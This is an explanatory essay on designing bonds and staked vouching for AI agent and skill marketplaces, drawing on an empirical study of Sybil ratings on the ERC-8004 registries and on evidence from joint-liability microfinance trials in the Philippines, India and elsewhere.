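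Even an 80% reward may not get an independent witness to come forward. *PACT* (Sharma, 2026), a draft proposal for contracts between agents, points out that a seller will pay up to the whole amount at risk to avoid a judgement. An author facing a $10,000 loss could offer a witness $9,000 to stay silent, which would leave both of them $1,000 better off than if the witness reported the breach. The deposit may also deter honest users, many of whom won't have $5,000 to spare.

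Burning the money, meaning making it permanently unspendable, would stop authors from recovering their bonds. But it wouldn't reward anyone for reporting a breach, so even a small bribe could buy a witness's silence. It also wouldn't compensate victims.

Moonbeam's *The bond should pay the victim* (2026) argues that when an agent fails, its slashed bond should go to the harmed party, up to the loss that the adjudicator finds, rather than being burned. Moonbeam reasons that people could then hire an unfamiliar agent relying on its guarantee, whereas burning the bond leaves them with a reason to avoid strangers. The article responds to a debate about *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard in which a client puts payment in escrow and a single evaluator decides whether an agent has completed the job. AgentBond, a proposal in the *ERC-8183* discussion, also sends the slashed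 bond to the client. Moonbeam has a commercial interest because it plans to offer guarantees for such jobs, and its own contracts weren't yet in use when it published the article.

Paying victims also improves reporting. Sharma notes that a victim who stands to recover $4,000 won't accept a $1,000 bribe. Victims also usually know about the harm before anyone else. Reporting seems to need encouragement. Moonbeam cites a participant in the ERC-8183 discussion who counted only 12 requests for a ruling on a ledger with 96,475 registered agents, though many of those agents may never have done any work.

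People could stage claims. A buyer could move $10,000 between their own wallets and claim that an honest author's skill stole it. A dishonest author could have an accomplice pose as a victim in the same way and empty the bond before the real victims file claims. Moonbeam's cap stops people from collecting more than they lost, but only if the adjudicator can tell real losses from fake ones. AgentVouch's limit on refunds is much safer against staged claims, because nobody profits from faking a claim for $5.

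Sharma's proposal combines several of these destinations in a fixed order:

1. The buyer gets back any payment still in escrow.
2. A separate fund reimburses the successful challenger's costs.
3. The bond compensates the buyer, up to a limit in the contract.
4. The challenger receives a bounty from what remains of the bond.
5. Anything left over goes to a neutral destination by default.

Suppose a skill author with a $10,000 bond causes $4,000 of proven losses, and the bounty is $1,000. The victims get $4,000, the reporter gets $1,000, and the remaining $5,000 goes to neither. An author who secretly reported their own breach would recover only the $1,000 bounty, instead of the $8,000 they would recover under SkillBond's rules. Of the published designs, this payout order handles the competing risks best, although somebody still has to verify the losses.

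Sharma would pay the full bounty to every party that independently discovers the same fraud, so that bribing discoverers to stay silent costs more. This part of the proposal looks weaker, because one person can pose as ten discoverers and the bond may not be large enough to pay them all.

### Passing losses up a chain of vouchers

AgentVouch slashes only the stakes of people who directly back an author. Some designers would go further and penalize backers for the behavior of everyone below them in a chain of vouches, so that people would consider whom their friends are likely to endorse.

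*Economic Trust Staking as an Access Control Mechanism* (Carroll, 2026), written for Percival Labs, addresses a related problem, customers who use fake accounts to copy AI companies' models. It proposes "cascading" penalties. A customer would need a stake and up to five vouchers to get full access. If the customer misused that access, each voucher would lose 25–100% of its stake and part of its own trust score, which would make its other endorsements less valuable. The proposal details losses only for the customer's own vouchers.

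Several of Carroll's safeguards protect people from unfair decisions but would also make these penalties a much weaker deterrent. No incident can cost anyone more than 50% of a stake, which conflicts with the top of the 25–100% range. A first offense brings only a warning and a lower score, so someone who needs to cheat only once would keep their entire stake, and the people who vouched for them would keep theirs.

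Backers already share losses on Polkadot, a blockchain where "nominators" stake money on the validators that run the network. According to Polkadot's *Offenses and Slashes*, a validator and its nominators can lose between 0.01% and 100% of their stakes, depending on the offense. Web3 Foundation's *Slashing mechanisms* explains that both lose the same percentage, so a validator with more backing loses more money in total. People are evidently willing to back others on these terms. But the losses reach only the validator's direct backers, and software can detect many of the offenses, such as signing two conflicting votes. Deciding whether a skill is malicious usually takes more judgement.

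Longer chains become expensive for the people at the top. Suppose everyone vouches for five others with $1,000 each, and each person has a 2% chance per year of a proven breach. If vouchers answer only for the people they back directly, each can expect to lose $100 a year. If a breach two steps away also costs a voucher $500, and one three steps away costs $250, the 25 people at the second step add about $250 to the expected loss and the 125 at the third add about $625. The total is about $975 a year on $5,000 of stakes, and most of it comes from people the voucher has probably never met.

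The penalty halves at each step in this example, but the number of people grows fivefold, so the more distant steps cost more in total. To prevent this, the penalty would have to fall by at least four-fifths at each step. Otherwise, sensible vouchers would demand much higher fees or back only people who promise not to vouch for anyone else. Newcomers would suffer most, since they depend on established members to take a chance on them.

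Sharma's contracts handle chains of subcontractors without this problem. If an agent hires another agent that fails, the first agent still owes its own client in full, and it can recover some of the cost from the subcontractor's bond. This prevents an agent from escaping a large obligation by passing the work to a company with almost no money that it secretly controls. Each party is liable only to whoever hired it, up to a maximum that both sides sign in advance, so it knows the most it can lose under the contract.

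## ERC-8004: what happened when agent ratings cost almost nothing

AgentVouch and similar projects put money behind endorsements but have published almost no record of use. By May 2026, reviewers had posted more than 150,000 ratings through ERC-8004, a draft standard for listing and rating agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, without having to put money at risk. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies these ratings on three blockchains and gives some idea of how far endorsements can be trusted when anyone can make one for a few cents or less.

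### Three registries, and where stakes were meant to enter

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three public registries. The first records identities. In the version now in use, each agent gets a numbered token, which its owner can sell or transfer. The token links to a registration file that describes the agent and lists the addresses where other software can reach it. An owner can register an agent without this file and add it later or not at all.

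The reputation registry holds ratings. A reviewer submits a number, optional tags for what the number measures, and an optional link to a file with evidence, such as proof of payment. The smart contract rejects ratings from the agent's registered owner or operator but accepts them from any other account.

Earlier drafts of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* were stricter. In one, an agent had to authorize each client before the client could rate it. A participant in the online discussion objected that this discouraged feedback without stopping Sybil identities. That seems right, since a dishonest author would authorize its own fake clients.

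The validation registry was meant to support staking. An agent's owner names a validator and asks it to check a piece of work, and the validator responds with a score from 0 to 100. De Rossi and colleagues imagined validators rerunning the job with their own money at risk, as well as checks based on secure hardware. But the registry only records requests and responses, and whatever system the validator belongs to has to handle rewards and slashing. The owner also chooses the validator, so a client still has to find out who the validator is and what it would lose by lying.

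Rerunning a job is most useful when an honest second run gives the same answer. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the same agent given the same task on two machines will usually produce different results, so a mismatch wouldn't prove that anyone cheated. AgentChain, a project whose developers described it in the discussion of *ERC-8004*, avoids this problem by checking repeatable computations. A worker and a challenger both lock up money, then narrow their disagreement to a single step that a smart contract can check. Eleven rounds are enough to find that step among four billion, and the loser is slashed. This can catch a worker who ran the wrong program, but not a skill that correctly ran a program for stealing passwords.

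AgentChain connected its system to the validation registry only on a test network. On April 26, 2026, QuickNode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* still listed the registry as awaiting launch on the main networks, and Xiong and colleagues found no such launch before their data ended on May 13. There was still no sign of a launch in July, when 0G Labs (2026) announced that ERC-8004 had come to its own blockchain but named only the identity and reputation registries.

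### Few registered agents offered a service

Xiong and colleagues collected data from Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, starting with the standard's launch in January 2026. By May 13, the three networks had 173,473 registered agents. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service. The share with a working service may be lower, because the count includes any agent whose valid file lists one, although the paper's summary describes these services as live.

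On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no link to a file. On BNB Smart Chain, most files were valid but repetitive. The same description of a trading agent appeared in 49,187 registrations, nearly all of them on BNB Smart Chain.

Some of these empty registrations have innocent explanations. A developer may reserve an identity before building the agent, and some platforms register agents in bulk for their users. An account associated with the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred all but 66 to other accounts. Still, the number of registrations is a poor measure of how many agents people could hire. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes a second study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, that also found many registrations and little activity.

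### What it cost to move a score

The registry can calculate an agent's average rating, and a single rating can move that average anywhere. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one more rating will move the average to a target t if its value is

(n + 1) × t − n × m

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. The contract would have accepted that number, because it allows values up to 10³⁸ in either direction.

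Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but an author could still add several perfect ones. The number of 100s needed to raise an average from m to t is then

n × (t − m) / (100 − t), rounded up

An agent with four ratings and an average of 88 needs only one more rating of 100 to pass 90. Where ratings appeared to use a 0–100 scale, the median agent on each blockchain needed one more such rating to reach 90.

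Reviewers pay only the network's transaction fee, and those using throwaway accounts have nothing else to lose. The median cost of a rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base.

The gains from fake ratings were probably small too. Among agents on Base with payments that Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median had received $0.70 in total, which they point out is 259 times the cost of a rating there. Past income is only a rough guide to what a fake rating could earn, and they couldn't match many of the payments to a particular agent. But if most agents were earning this little, attackers didn't yet have much to gain from the registry.

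The averages would be hard to interpret even if every reviewer were honest. On Base, the number in 732 records was revenue, typically above 1,600, and all 2,946 records tagged "trade" had a value of zero. Some reviewers scored agents out of 5 and others out of 100 under the same tag.

ERC-8004 does not present the raw average as a measure of trust. It leaves the scale open so that developers can record different things, warns about Sybil identities, and requires anyone requesting an average to choose which reviewers to include. It relies on other services to assess the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that these services had not yet emerged, although a few projects calculate their own scores.

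### Flagging reviewers through shared funding

A new blockchain account usually needs some of the network's currency before it can do anything. Xiong and colleagues looked up who first sent currency to each reviewer, who first funded that sender, and so on. If several reviewers traced back to the same source, they flagged those reviewers as probable Sybil identities. They also linked accounts across the three blockchains and didn't count smart contracts as funders.

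| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Share of rated agents left with no ratings after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The rule could easily flag innocent people. Two strangers who buy cryptocurrency on the same exchange and withdraw it to new accounts may both have the exchange as their first funder. Staff whose employer funds their accounts would also share a first funder, as would hackathon participants who each get a few dollars from the organizer. Tracing the money back through several senders makes such accidental links more likely. The paper doesn't mention any exception for exchanges or estimate how often the rule is wrong.

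The rule could also flag honest software. Ethereum's earlier draft allowed for "watch tower" services that rate the same agent repeatedly, and a company might run one from several accounts. The rule also misses cheats who fund each account from a different exchange. So the true share of fake reviewers could be higher or lower than the table shows.

Some groups' behavior is stronger evidence of coordination than their shared funding. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 accounts with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents. That was about three-quarters of all the ratings there, and 73% of them gave a score of exactly 70. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts never did anything again. The main rule would apparently have missed this group because it ignores smart contracts.

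It's less clear what these reviewers wanted. On Ethereum, some agents had both flagged and unflagged ratings, and removing the flagged ones lowered their scores by a median of 11 points. The drop was 15.9 points for agents with a valid registration file and a declared service. That would fit someone promoting the agents most likely to attract clients. But on BNB Smart Chain, removing flagged ratings raised the median score by 9.1 points, and on Base it made almost no difference. About 41% of the rated agents on Base had no link to a registration file, so praising them is unlikely to have won many customers. Some of these ratings may have come from developers testing their software.

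Ratings may also partly measure how busy an agent is. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a separate study of Ethereum up to June 9, 2026, found that more active agents had better reputations, even after the scores were adjusted. The study suggests this is probably because they had more chances to receive feedback.

### Would tying ratings to payments help?

Xiong and colleagues sent their main findings to the Ethereum team behind the standard and revised the paper after receiving feedback. They don't say what the team told them, and the team doesn't seem to have replied publicly. The paper recommends several changes, including a standard test for whether an agent is live and a fixed scale for each kind of rating.

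It also recommends replacing the average with a measure such as the median, so that one extreme rating can't decide the result. A cheat would need to write about half of an agent's ratings to control the median. That would protect an agent with hundreds of honest reviews, but flagged reviewers already wrote more than 90% of the ratings on Base and BNB Smart Chain.

A more promising proposal is to require each rating to refer to a payment or completed task that others can verify. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain lacked this evidence. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment used by x402, a popular payment system for agents. Some of the others may have used free agents or paid another way, and a strict payment rule would stop them from leaving ratings.

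The few ratings that did cite payments don't look any better. On Base, 770 ratings included a supposed proof of payment, and 92.6% of them came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues blame this on the fact that nobody checks the proofs. But 669 of the ratings cited payment codes that matched real transactions, nearly all of them into one shared escrow contract. There are at least three possible explanations:

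- The reviewers cited other people's payments.
- They paid agents that they controlled.
- They were genuine customers whom the funding rule wrongly flagged.

Checking that the reviewer paid the agent being rated would rule out only the first. An author can still hire their own agent from a second account. If the job costs $5 and the platform keeps 10%, the author gets $4.50 back, so the fake rating costs about $0.50. That is about 185 times the current cost on Base, but the author could instead buy a one-cent job and pay a tenth of a cent in fees. Weighting each rating by the fees the author can't recover would be safer than weighting it by the size of the payment.

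Two projects already base their scores on money changing hands. In the discussion of *ERC-8004*, Assay Protocol's developers say it runs on Base's main network and posts a rating after every successful payment from escrow. They don't mention posting one when a job fails. AgentBond, which was still on a test network, calculates reputation from completed jobs, disputes and slashed bonds. Its developers claim that nobody can fake this record because every entry is a blockchain transaction, but an author can create real transactions by hiring their own agent.

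### Making influence more expensive

Xiong and colleagues also want the cost of a rating to rise with its influence. They suggest either giving more weight to reviewers who have made larger payments or requiring a stake that reviewers lose if someone successfully disputes their rating. The second option would turn a rating into a small staked vouch. None of the ratings in the study carried a stake, so its results can't show how well this would work.

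A refundable stake costs very little if nobody takes it. At 5% interest, locking up $10 for a month costs about four cents. The operator with 80 accounts on Base would have had to lock up $800 but would have lost only about $3.30 in interest. To deter this operator, someone would have to prove the ratings false, and the paper doesn't say who would judge disputes. Nobody can easily prove that an agent didn't deserve 70 out of 100 for "personality", a real tag on BNB Smart Chain. Stakes would work better behind claims that an adjudicator can check, such as "I paid this agent and it delivered the file."

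Another participant in the ERC-8004 discussion proposed that agents themselves put up stakes, with larger stakes required for more valuable tasks. Agents with good records could earn tokens, which they could use to reduce their own required stake or lend to newcomers, losing some if the newcomer misbehaved. Lending tokens this way is staked vouching, but it would be risky to base it on the current ratings. If a good record consisted of ratings that cost a fraction of a cent, an author could fake a record for their own agent and use the tokens it earned as collateral.

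Rewarding agents for having many ratings has the same weakness. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed add-on, gives an agent's score full weight once it has 1,024 ratings. At the median cost on Base, an author could buy that many for $2.76. TAP also lets designated accounts deduct points from agents that misbehave, but their operators could still register new ones.

Xiong and colleagues would also limit how much influence each funder or verified identity can have. A limit per funder might force thousands of customers of one exchange to share a single reviewer's influence, while cheats could get around it by funding their accounts from several exchanges. A limit per verified identity would be fairer but could expose reviewers' names. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* proposes cryptographic credentials that let people leave feedback without revealing their accounts and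 prevent them from using the same credential twice. Like the once-in-a-lifetime identifiers that Friedman and Resnick proposed, these credentials would limit fake reviewers only if the issuer made it hard for one person to get many.

Any new cost may also drive away honest reviewers first. A satisfied customer gains almost nothing by leaving a rating and may not bother if it means locking up $10, while an author who expects the rating to bring in $100 of business will gladly lock it up.

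## Joint-liability microfinance: borrowers who answer for each other's debts

Reviewers on ERC-8004 risked nothing, and AgentVouch's vouchers have so far staked only free test tokens. Microfinance borrowers have been paying for one another's defaults for decades, and economists have run randomized trials to test whether this makes people repay.

Microfinance means small loans and other financial services for poor people, most of whom have no collateral. The Grameen Bank in Bangladesh pioneered the practice of having these borrowers guarantee each other's loans.

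### How a group loan works

*Group versus individual liability* (Giné and Karlan, 2014) describes a program of this kind at the Green Bank of Caraga, a rural bank in the Philippines. Its clients were women with small businesses. Between 15 and 30 women from the same village formed a lending center and divided into groups of five. A first loan was 1,000 to 5,000 pesos (about $18 to $90), which the borrower repaid over 8 to 25 weeks at weekly meetings, in front of the other members. If she missed a payment, the other four in her group had to cover it, and if they couldn't, the whole center had to.

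Each borrower and her neighbors therefore vouched for one another. She put up little money in advance, apart from compulsory savings, part of which served as collateral for the group. Her main stake was her next loan, because women who repaid could usually borrow more, and under strict joint liability one unpaid debt cuts off the whole group from further loans. The bank knew little about the borrower and relied on people who knew more, much like someone choosing a skill from a marketplace.

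Most programs combine two features that Giné and Karlan distinguish: group liability, which is the duty to cover other borrowers' debts, and group lending, which may only mean that borrowers meet to make their payments together. A program with both can have an excellent repayment record even if the liability contributes nothing to it.

### Why neighbors might make good guarantors

In 1990, Joseph Stiglitz argued that joint liability encourages borrowers to monitor each other. A woman who would have to cover her neighbor's loan has a reason to object if the neighbor takes big risks with the money, and she lives close enough to notice. In Giné and Karlan's summary of the argument, borrowers then choose safer investments, so the lender can charge less interest. Hal Varian's *Monitoring Agents with Other Agents*, also from 1990, belongs to a wider literature on when an employer or lender should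 make people responsible for one another rather than deal with each separately.

Ghatak (1999) considers what happens earlier, when borrowers choose their partners. Suppose safe borrowers fail 5% of the time and risky ones fail 30% of the time. Whoever succeeds must pay 100 if her partner fails. Everyone would like a safe partner, but safe borrowers benefit more from having one, because they are more often solvent when the bill arrives:

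- A safe borrower who swaps a risky partner for a safe one saves 0.95 × 0.25 × 100, or about 24.
- A risky borrower who does the same saves 0.70 × 0.25 × 100, or 17.5.

A risky borrower would pay at most 17.5 to partner with a safe one, but the safe borrower would want at least 24 to accept. So safe borrowers pair up with each other, leaving risky borrowers to do the same. Each borrower in a safe pair can expect to pay about 5 for the other's failures, compared with 21 in a risky pair. Joint liability therefore costs risky borrowers more, even though the lender never learns which borrowers are risky.

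The third theory concerns enforcement. Besley and Coate (1995), in *Group lending, repayment incentives and social collateral*, modeled borrowers who can punish each other socially, for example by refusing to help a neighbor who has let the group down. They found that joint liability can raise repayment but can also make a borrower default when she would have repaid an individual loan.

### How one failure can cause another

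Suppose two borrowers each owe 100, and defaulting costs a borrower 150, mostly in lost future loans. If each were liable only for her own loan, a solvent borrower would pay, since 100 is less than 150. Under joint liability, if her partner fails, she owes 200. Paying only her own 100 wouldn't help, because the lender would still treat the group as in default. She does better to pay nothing and lose 150 than to pay 200.

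If she would also lose her neighbors' goodwill by defaulting, and that goodwill is worth 60 to her, she would lose 210 in total, so she pays the 200.

The effect of joint liability on the lender depends on how often only one of two borrowers fails. If each has an independent 10% chance of failing, neither fails 81% of the time and exactly one fails 18% of the time.

| Arrangement | Lender collects if one borrower fails | Average collected out of 200 |
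|---|---|---|
| Separate loans | 100 | 180 |
| Joint liability, no social sanction | 0 | 162 |
| Joint liability, sanction worth 60 | 200 | 198 |
| Each answers for only 40 of the other's debt | 140 | 187 |

With strong social sanctions, joint liability recovers nearly everything. Without them, the lender would do better with two separate loans.

*Optimal (Partial) Group Liability in Microfinance Lending* (2012) recommends the compromise shown in the last row. A solvent borrower who owes 140 after her partner fails still prefers paying to losing 150. The paper's model predicts that more liability makes group members help each other more, until it leads them to default deliberately.

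Vouchers can't avoid losing stakes they have already locked, but they can leave instead of adding more. Suppose two authors may sell skills on a marketplace only while they keep a joint stake topped up, and each expects $1,500 in future profits. One of them steals from users, and slashing leaves the stake $2,000 short. The honest author would have to pay $2,000 to protect $1,500, so she leaves, and the users of her good skill lose its maintainer. She would have stayed if her liability had been capped at $1,400. The contracts that Sharma proposes, in which both sides sign a maximum in advance, would allow such a cap.

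### What happened when a Philippine bank removed the liability

Giné and Karlan's first trial began in August 2004 on the island of Leyte, where Green Bank had 161 lending centers with 3,285 clients. Eight more centers joined later. The bank converted 80 randomly chosen centers to individual liability in three waves, ending in May 2005. Clients still met and paid together every week but no longer had to cover each other's debts. No group objected, and researchers often saw clients clap at the announcement.

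Over the next two to three years, the change made almost no difference to the money the bank recovered. Among existing clients, the share of a loan still unpaid on its due date changed by −0.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of 0.2. The trial measured the number of late payers less precisely. About 3% of loans had something overdue a month after the due date, and the estimated effect on that figure was 1.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of 2.2. This estimate has a minus sign in the paper's text and a plus sign in its table. If the plus sign is right, the number of late payers could have doubled without the bank losing much.

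All the existing clients had joined under group liability, so the conversion couldn't undo any screening they had done. This makes the trial a good test of monitoring and enforcement. The researchers also looked separately at 2,985 loans that clients had taken before the conversion and finished repaying afterwards. Default didn't change for these loans either.

Clients did watch each other more closely when they were liable for each other's debts. In a November 2005 survey, clients of converted centers knew less about how many payments the others had missed, and newer clients were about 6 percentage points worse at predicting who would miss one. But the extra monitoring under joint liability didn't reduce default, so a voucher's diligence may not be of much use to the people who rely on it.

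The results on screening were stranger, because existing members knew newcomers better in converted centers than in centers that kept joint liability. Giné and Karlan suggest that people were more willing to invite friends when they no longer had to punish them for defaulting. New clients in converted centers also reported less difficulty making payments, perhaps because reliable people had been reluctant to join when they might have to pay for others. These comparisons can't fully separate screening from what happened after people joined. A South African lender tested the two more directly by paying clients when their friends repaid.

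Converted centers also attracted more new clients. By May 2007, 26 converted centers had closed, compared with 37 of the centers that kept group liability. But loans were smaller, so total lending didn't increase.

The second trial covered new areas, where people knew the terms before they joined. Between August 2005 and August 2007, the researchers randomly assigned 124 villages to group liability, individual liability, or group liability for the first loan only. Records up to May 2008 showed no significant difference in repayment.

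This result is harder to interpret because the bank's staff opened centers in only 27 of the 43 villages assigned to group liability, 23 of the 41 assigned to individual liability and 18 of the 40 assigned to the mixed version. Some staff were unwilling to lend without guarantors in places they considered risky. If they avoided the riskiest villages only when there were no guarantors, the comparison would make individual liability look safer than it is.

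Even in the first trial, the bank gave up only a fairly mild form of group liability, since it had already been giving new loans to reliable clients whose partners were in default. It also visited borrowers' businesses, offered larger loans to those who repaid, and made everyone pay in public. The trial shows that liability this mild added little to those practices.

### Why an Indian lender got the opposite result

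Saath, a nonprofit lender in Ahmedabad, India, made the opposite change in November 2007, from individual loans to group loans. Clients switched when they finished repaying their individual loans. Carpena, Cole and colleagues (2012), in *Liability Structure in Small-Scale Finance*, followed 276 clients who borrowed both ways. They found that these clients missed almost 20% of monthly payments on individual loans and 0.1% on group loans. After adjusting for differences between clients and between months, they estimated that group lending reduced missed payments by 11.2 percentage points. Mahmud (2015), in *Repaying Microcredit Loans*, also found that repayment improved significantly when a lender in Pakistan made the same switch.

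Several differences could explain why liability mattered more at Saath.

The simplest explanation is that Saath had more room to improve. Its clients were missing a fifth of their payments, while Green Bank's clients left only about 0.2% of their loans unpaid on the due date.

Saath made other changes at the same time. Average loans grew from about 10,000 to 18,000 rupees, which may have given people more reason to stay in good standing. A group leader began to collect everyone's payments. If one member couldn't pay, the field officer called the group together and collected the money from the others, so some clients with perfect records may have had help. The interest rate also rose from 18% to 24%, which should have made repayment harder and makes the improvement more impressive.

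Almost 80% of the clients who could have moved from an individual loan to a group loan didn't. The study compares each remaining client with her own earlier record, so the departure of bad payers doesn't explain the result. But it can't show how joint liability would have affected the clients who left, and they may have been the ones who expected it to go badly.

The individual loans had guarantors too. Each borrower needed two people with savings at Saath, and the savings of all three together had to cover the loan. These rules amounted to staked vouching, but Saath hardly ever took a guarantor's savings and didn't strictly require guarantors to keep the money in their accounts. The group loans replaced this rarely enforced guarantee with one that field officers collected on, usually at a borrower's home. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to, because the stake that did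 little at Saath was rarely enforced, and the one that Green Bank relaxed with little effect had been only loosely enforced.

The Philippine clients may also have kept helping each other without a contract. *Group lending without joint liability* (de Quidt, Fetzer and Ghatak, 2016) shows how this can work better than a formal duty. A woman whose friend can't pay will help if she can afford to, to protect the friendship. If she can't, she can still pay her own debt, which strict joint liability would give her no reason to do.

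This depends on how much the friendship is worth. In de Quidt and colleagues' simulations, borrowers are about 32% worse off without formal liability if the friendship is worth 10% of the loan, but slightly better off if it is worth 50%. Green Bank's results fit this pattern, since clients with weak social ties were more likely to have trouble repaying after the conversion than clients with strong ones.

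Repaying in public probably matters too. *Psychological and Social Motivations in Microfinance Contracts* reports an experiment in Pakistan in which joint liability nearly doubled people's effort when they repaid in private. The Philippine trials never tested private repayment. A field experiment in Mongolia by Attanasio and colleagues compared group and individual loans without compulsory meetings. It found no difference in repayment, but the individual borrowers had to provide collateral.

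### Relying on someone else to pay

Joint liability works partly as insurance, and insured people sometimes take more risks. In the earlier example, the threat of a social sanction makes a solvent borrower cover her partner's debt. Each borrower can now choose between a safe project that always earns 220 and a gamble that earns 400 half the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble earns less on average.

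A borrower on her own would choose the safe project, which leaves her with 120 after she repays 100. The gamble would leave her with 300 half the time and cost her 150 the other half, for an average of 75. But if her partner will pay when she loses, the gamble is worth an average of 150 to her. If she takes it, her partner, who chose the safe project, keeps an average of 70 instead of 120.

The partner could prevent this by threatening a penalty of more than 60 whenever a gamble fails, provided she can tell a gamble from bad luck.

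People do behave this way in experiments. Carpena and colleagues describe a study in which Greg Fischer had real microfinance clients make investment decisions under different contracts. Group liability led them to take more risk because they free-rode on their partners' insurance. *Microfinance Games* (Giné, Jakiela and colleagues, 2010) reports on similar games in Lima, Peru. Group lending again increased risk-taking, though less when players chose their own partners. The prospect of losing future loans made players more cautious even when they borrowed alone.

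An author with generous vouchers could become careless in the same way. If the vouchers will compensate users for any harm, the author can save money by skipping tests. Making the author lose money before the vouchers do, as AgentVouch does for paid skills, reduces this temptation.

### When borrowers collude against the lender

If a lender knew which defaulters could have repaid, it could punish only them and forgive the rest. Giné and Karlan describe a design by Rai and Sjöström in which, to find out, the lender asks each borrower how her partner's business did. It then penalizes those who could have paid but didn't.

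Borrowers can defeat a lender that relies on their reports about each other by agreeing to lie. Suppose two solvent borrowers owe 100 each, and the lender forgives anyone whose partner confirms that her business failed. Each confirms the other's false claim and saves 100. The lender could offer a reward for the truth, but the other borrower would pay up to 100 for the informer's silence, and suppose the informer would also lose a friendship she values at 60. The reward would have to exceed 160 to expose a debt of 100, and a reward that large would tempt people to make false accusations.

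So close ties can make collusion easier as well as sanctions stronger. *Using Repayment Data to Test Across Models of Joint Liability Lending* (Ahlin and Townsend, 2007) found that, in Thailand, groups whose members shared more with each other had worse repayment records. Repayment was better where the whole village was more likely to refuse loans to a defaulter. These are correlations, and people may share more when times are hard, but they suggest that friendlier groups are not always more reliable.

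Jean-Jacques Laffont and his co-authors worked out how lenders should respond. He and N'Guessan studied lenders who can't tell good borrowers from bad ones, a problem he returned to in *Collusion and group lending with adverse selection* (Laffont, 2003). With Patrick Rey, he studied lenders who can't see how hard borrowers work. In their model, collusion reduces the benefits of group lending but doesn't eliminate them. A lender can assume that members will coordinate and design the contract so that the group as a whole still does best by working and repaying.

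A skill marketplace could likewise set its stakes on the assumption that every author and their vouchers are colluding.

### A mass default in Kolar

In 2008, several microfinance companies were competing for clients in Kolar, a town in southern India. Loan officers often lent to women who already owed money elsewhere, and the local silk industry had slumped. On January 28, 2009, after months of complaints about debt, a local Muslim committee told Muslims to stop repaying these loans, saying that charging interest was forbidden. Muslim borrowers stopped paying immediately.

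The ban didn't apply to Hindus, but many of them stopped repaying too. *Strategic Default in joint liability groups* (Giné, Krishnaswamy and Ponce, 2011) examined 54,435 loans from seven lenders. After the ban, Hindus became about 5 percentage points more likely to default for each additional 10 percentage points in the Muslim share of their lending center.

The pattern also held among Hindus who borrowed through several mixed centers. The same woman was more likely to default in a center with many Muslims than in one with few. She is unlikely to have simply run out of money or stopped feeling ashamed of default, since either should have affected all her loans. In a survey, 89% of the Hindus who had missed payments said they'd had the money but chose not to pay. The paper is a preliminary draft, but these findings are strong evidence that joint liability spread the default.

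Besley and Coate's reasoning explains why. Suppose ten borrowers each owe 100, default costs each of them 150, and those who can pay split the debts of those who can't. If three can't pay, the other seven each owe about 143, so they pay. If a fourth can't pay, the remaining six each owe about 167, so they all default. One extra failure means the lender collects nothing instead of everything. Borrowers who expect a fourth failure will also default, even if it never happens.

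Giné and Karlan report that 80% of borrowing groups in Kolar repaid either everything or nothing, compared with only 20% of neighborhoods. If people had mainly been copying their neighbors, neighborhoods should have shown the same all-or-nothing pattern.

The lenders made things worse by refusing to reschedule payments or treat members individually. Members who were willing to pay saw no point in doing so, since the lenders would list them as defaulters anyway. Giné and colleagues conclude that more flexibility might have prevented some defaults.

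In an earlier crisis, in March 2006, an official in India's Krishna district told people to stop repaying microloans, and within two days everyone had. Spandana, a more flexible lender, publicly dropped joint liability and promised new loans to anyone who repaid. By November 2009 it had recovered about 45% of the money. Breza, in *Peer Effects and Loan Repayment*, estimates that a borrower was 10–15 percentage points more likely to repay if everyone else in her center did, so people who resumed paying drew others back even though they were no longer liable for each other's debts.

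A pool of vouchers could collapse as Kolar's groups did if members had to cover each other's losses. Many skills depend on the same outside code, so software failures can also happen together. One hijacked dependency could trigger claims against dozens of honest authors, and those who could still pay would have good reason to leave. This would be much less likely if each voucher could pay a fixed share and keep their good standing.

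### What software authors have in common with borrowers

Some authors know each other's work as well as neighbors know each other's businesses. People who have maintained a project together for years know who tests their code and who ignores security reports. But if five strangers on a marketplace had to form a group, Ghatak's sorting would barely work, because none of them could recognize a safe partner.

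Repeated contact is also less informative in software. A borrower has to make a payment every week, so repayment problems show up early, and nobody needs an adjudicator to decide whether she has paid. But a software author who plans to steal passwords can behave well through a hundred weekly meetings. Regular contact might still reveal neglect, such as an overdue security fix or an abandoned code repository.

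Social sanctions depend on people being unable to leave. A woman who defaults in a Philippine village still lives there, whereas an author working under a pseudonym can open a new account. Colleagues and long-standing collaborators who use their real names have more to lose. Authors also need an incentive like the larger loan that borrowers can get after repaying. A marketplace could give reliable authors more prominent listings or access to more sensitive data, as long as newcomers couldn't get the same benefits immediately.

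Weekly meetings in a village also ensure that a group's five members are five different people, whereas an author could fill an online group of five with their own accounts.

Groups also work best when their members face similar risks. Armendariz and Morduch (2000) explain in *Microfinance Beyond Group Lending* that group programs suit people who are just starting small businesses but tend to restrict wealthier borrowers. BancoSol, a large lender in Bolivia, and Grameen stopped using group lending with their wealthier and most established clients. Someone with a small loan doesn't want to guarantee a large one. Likewise, a developer whose skill has 100 users would be foolish to answer for one that runs on 26,000 agents.

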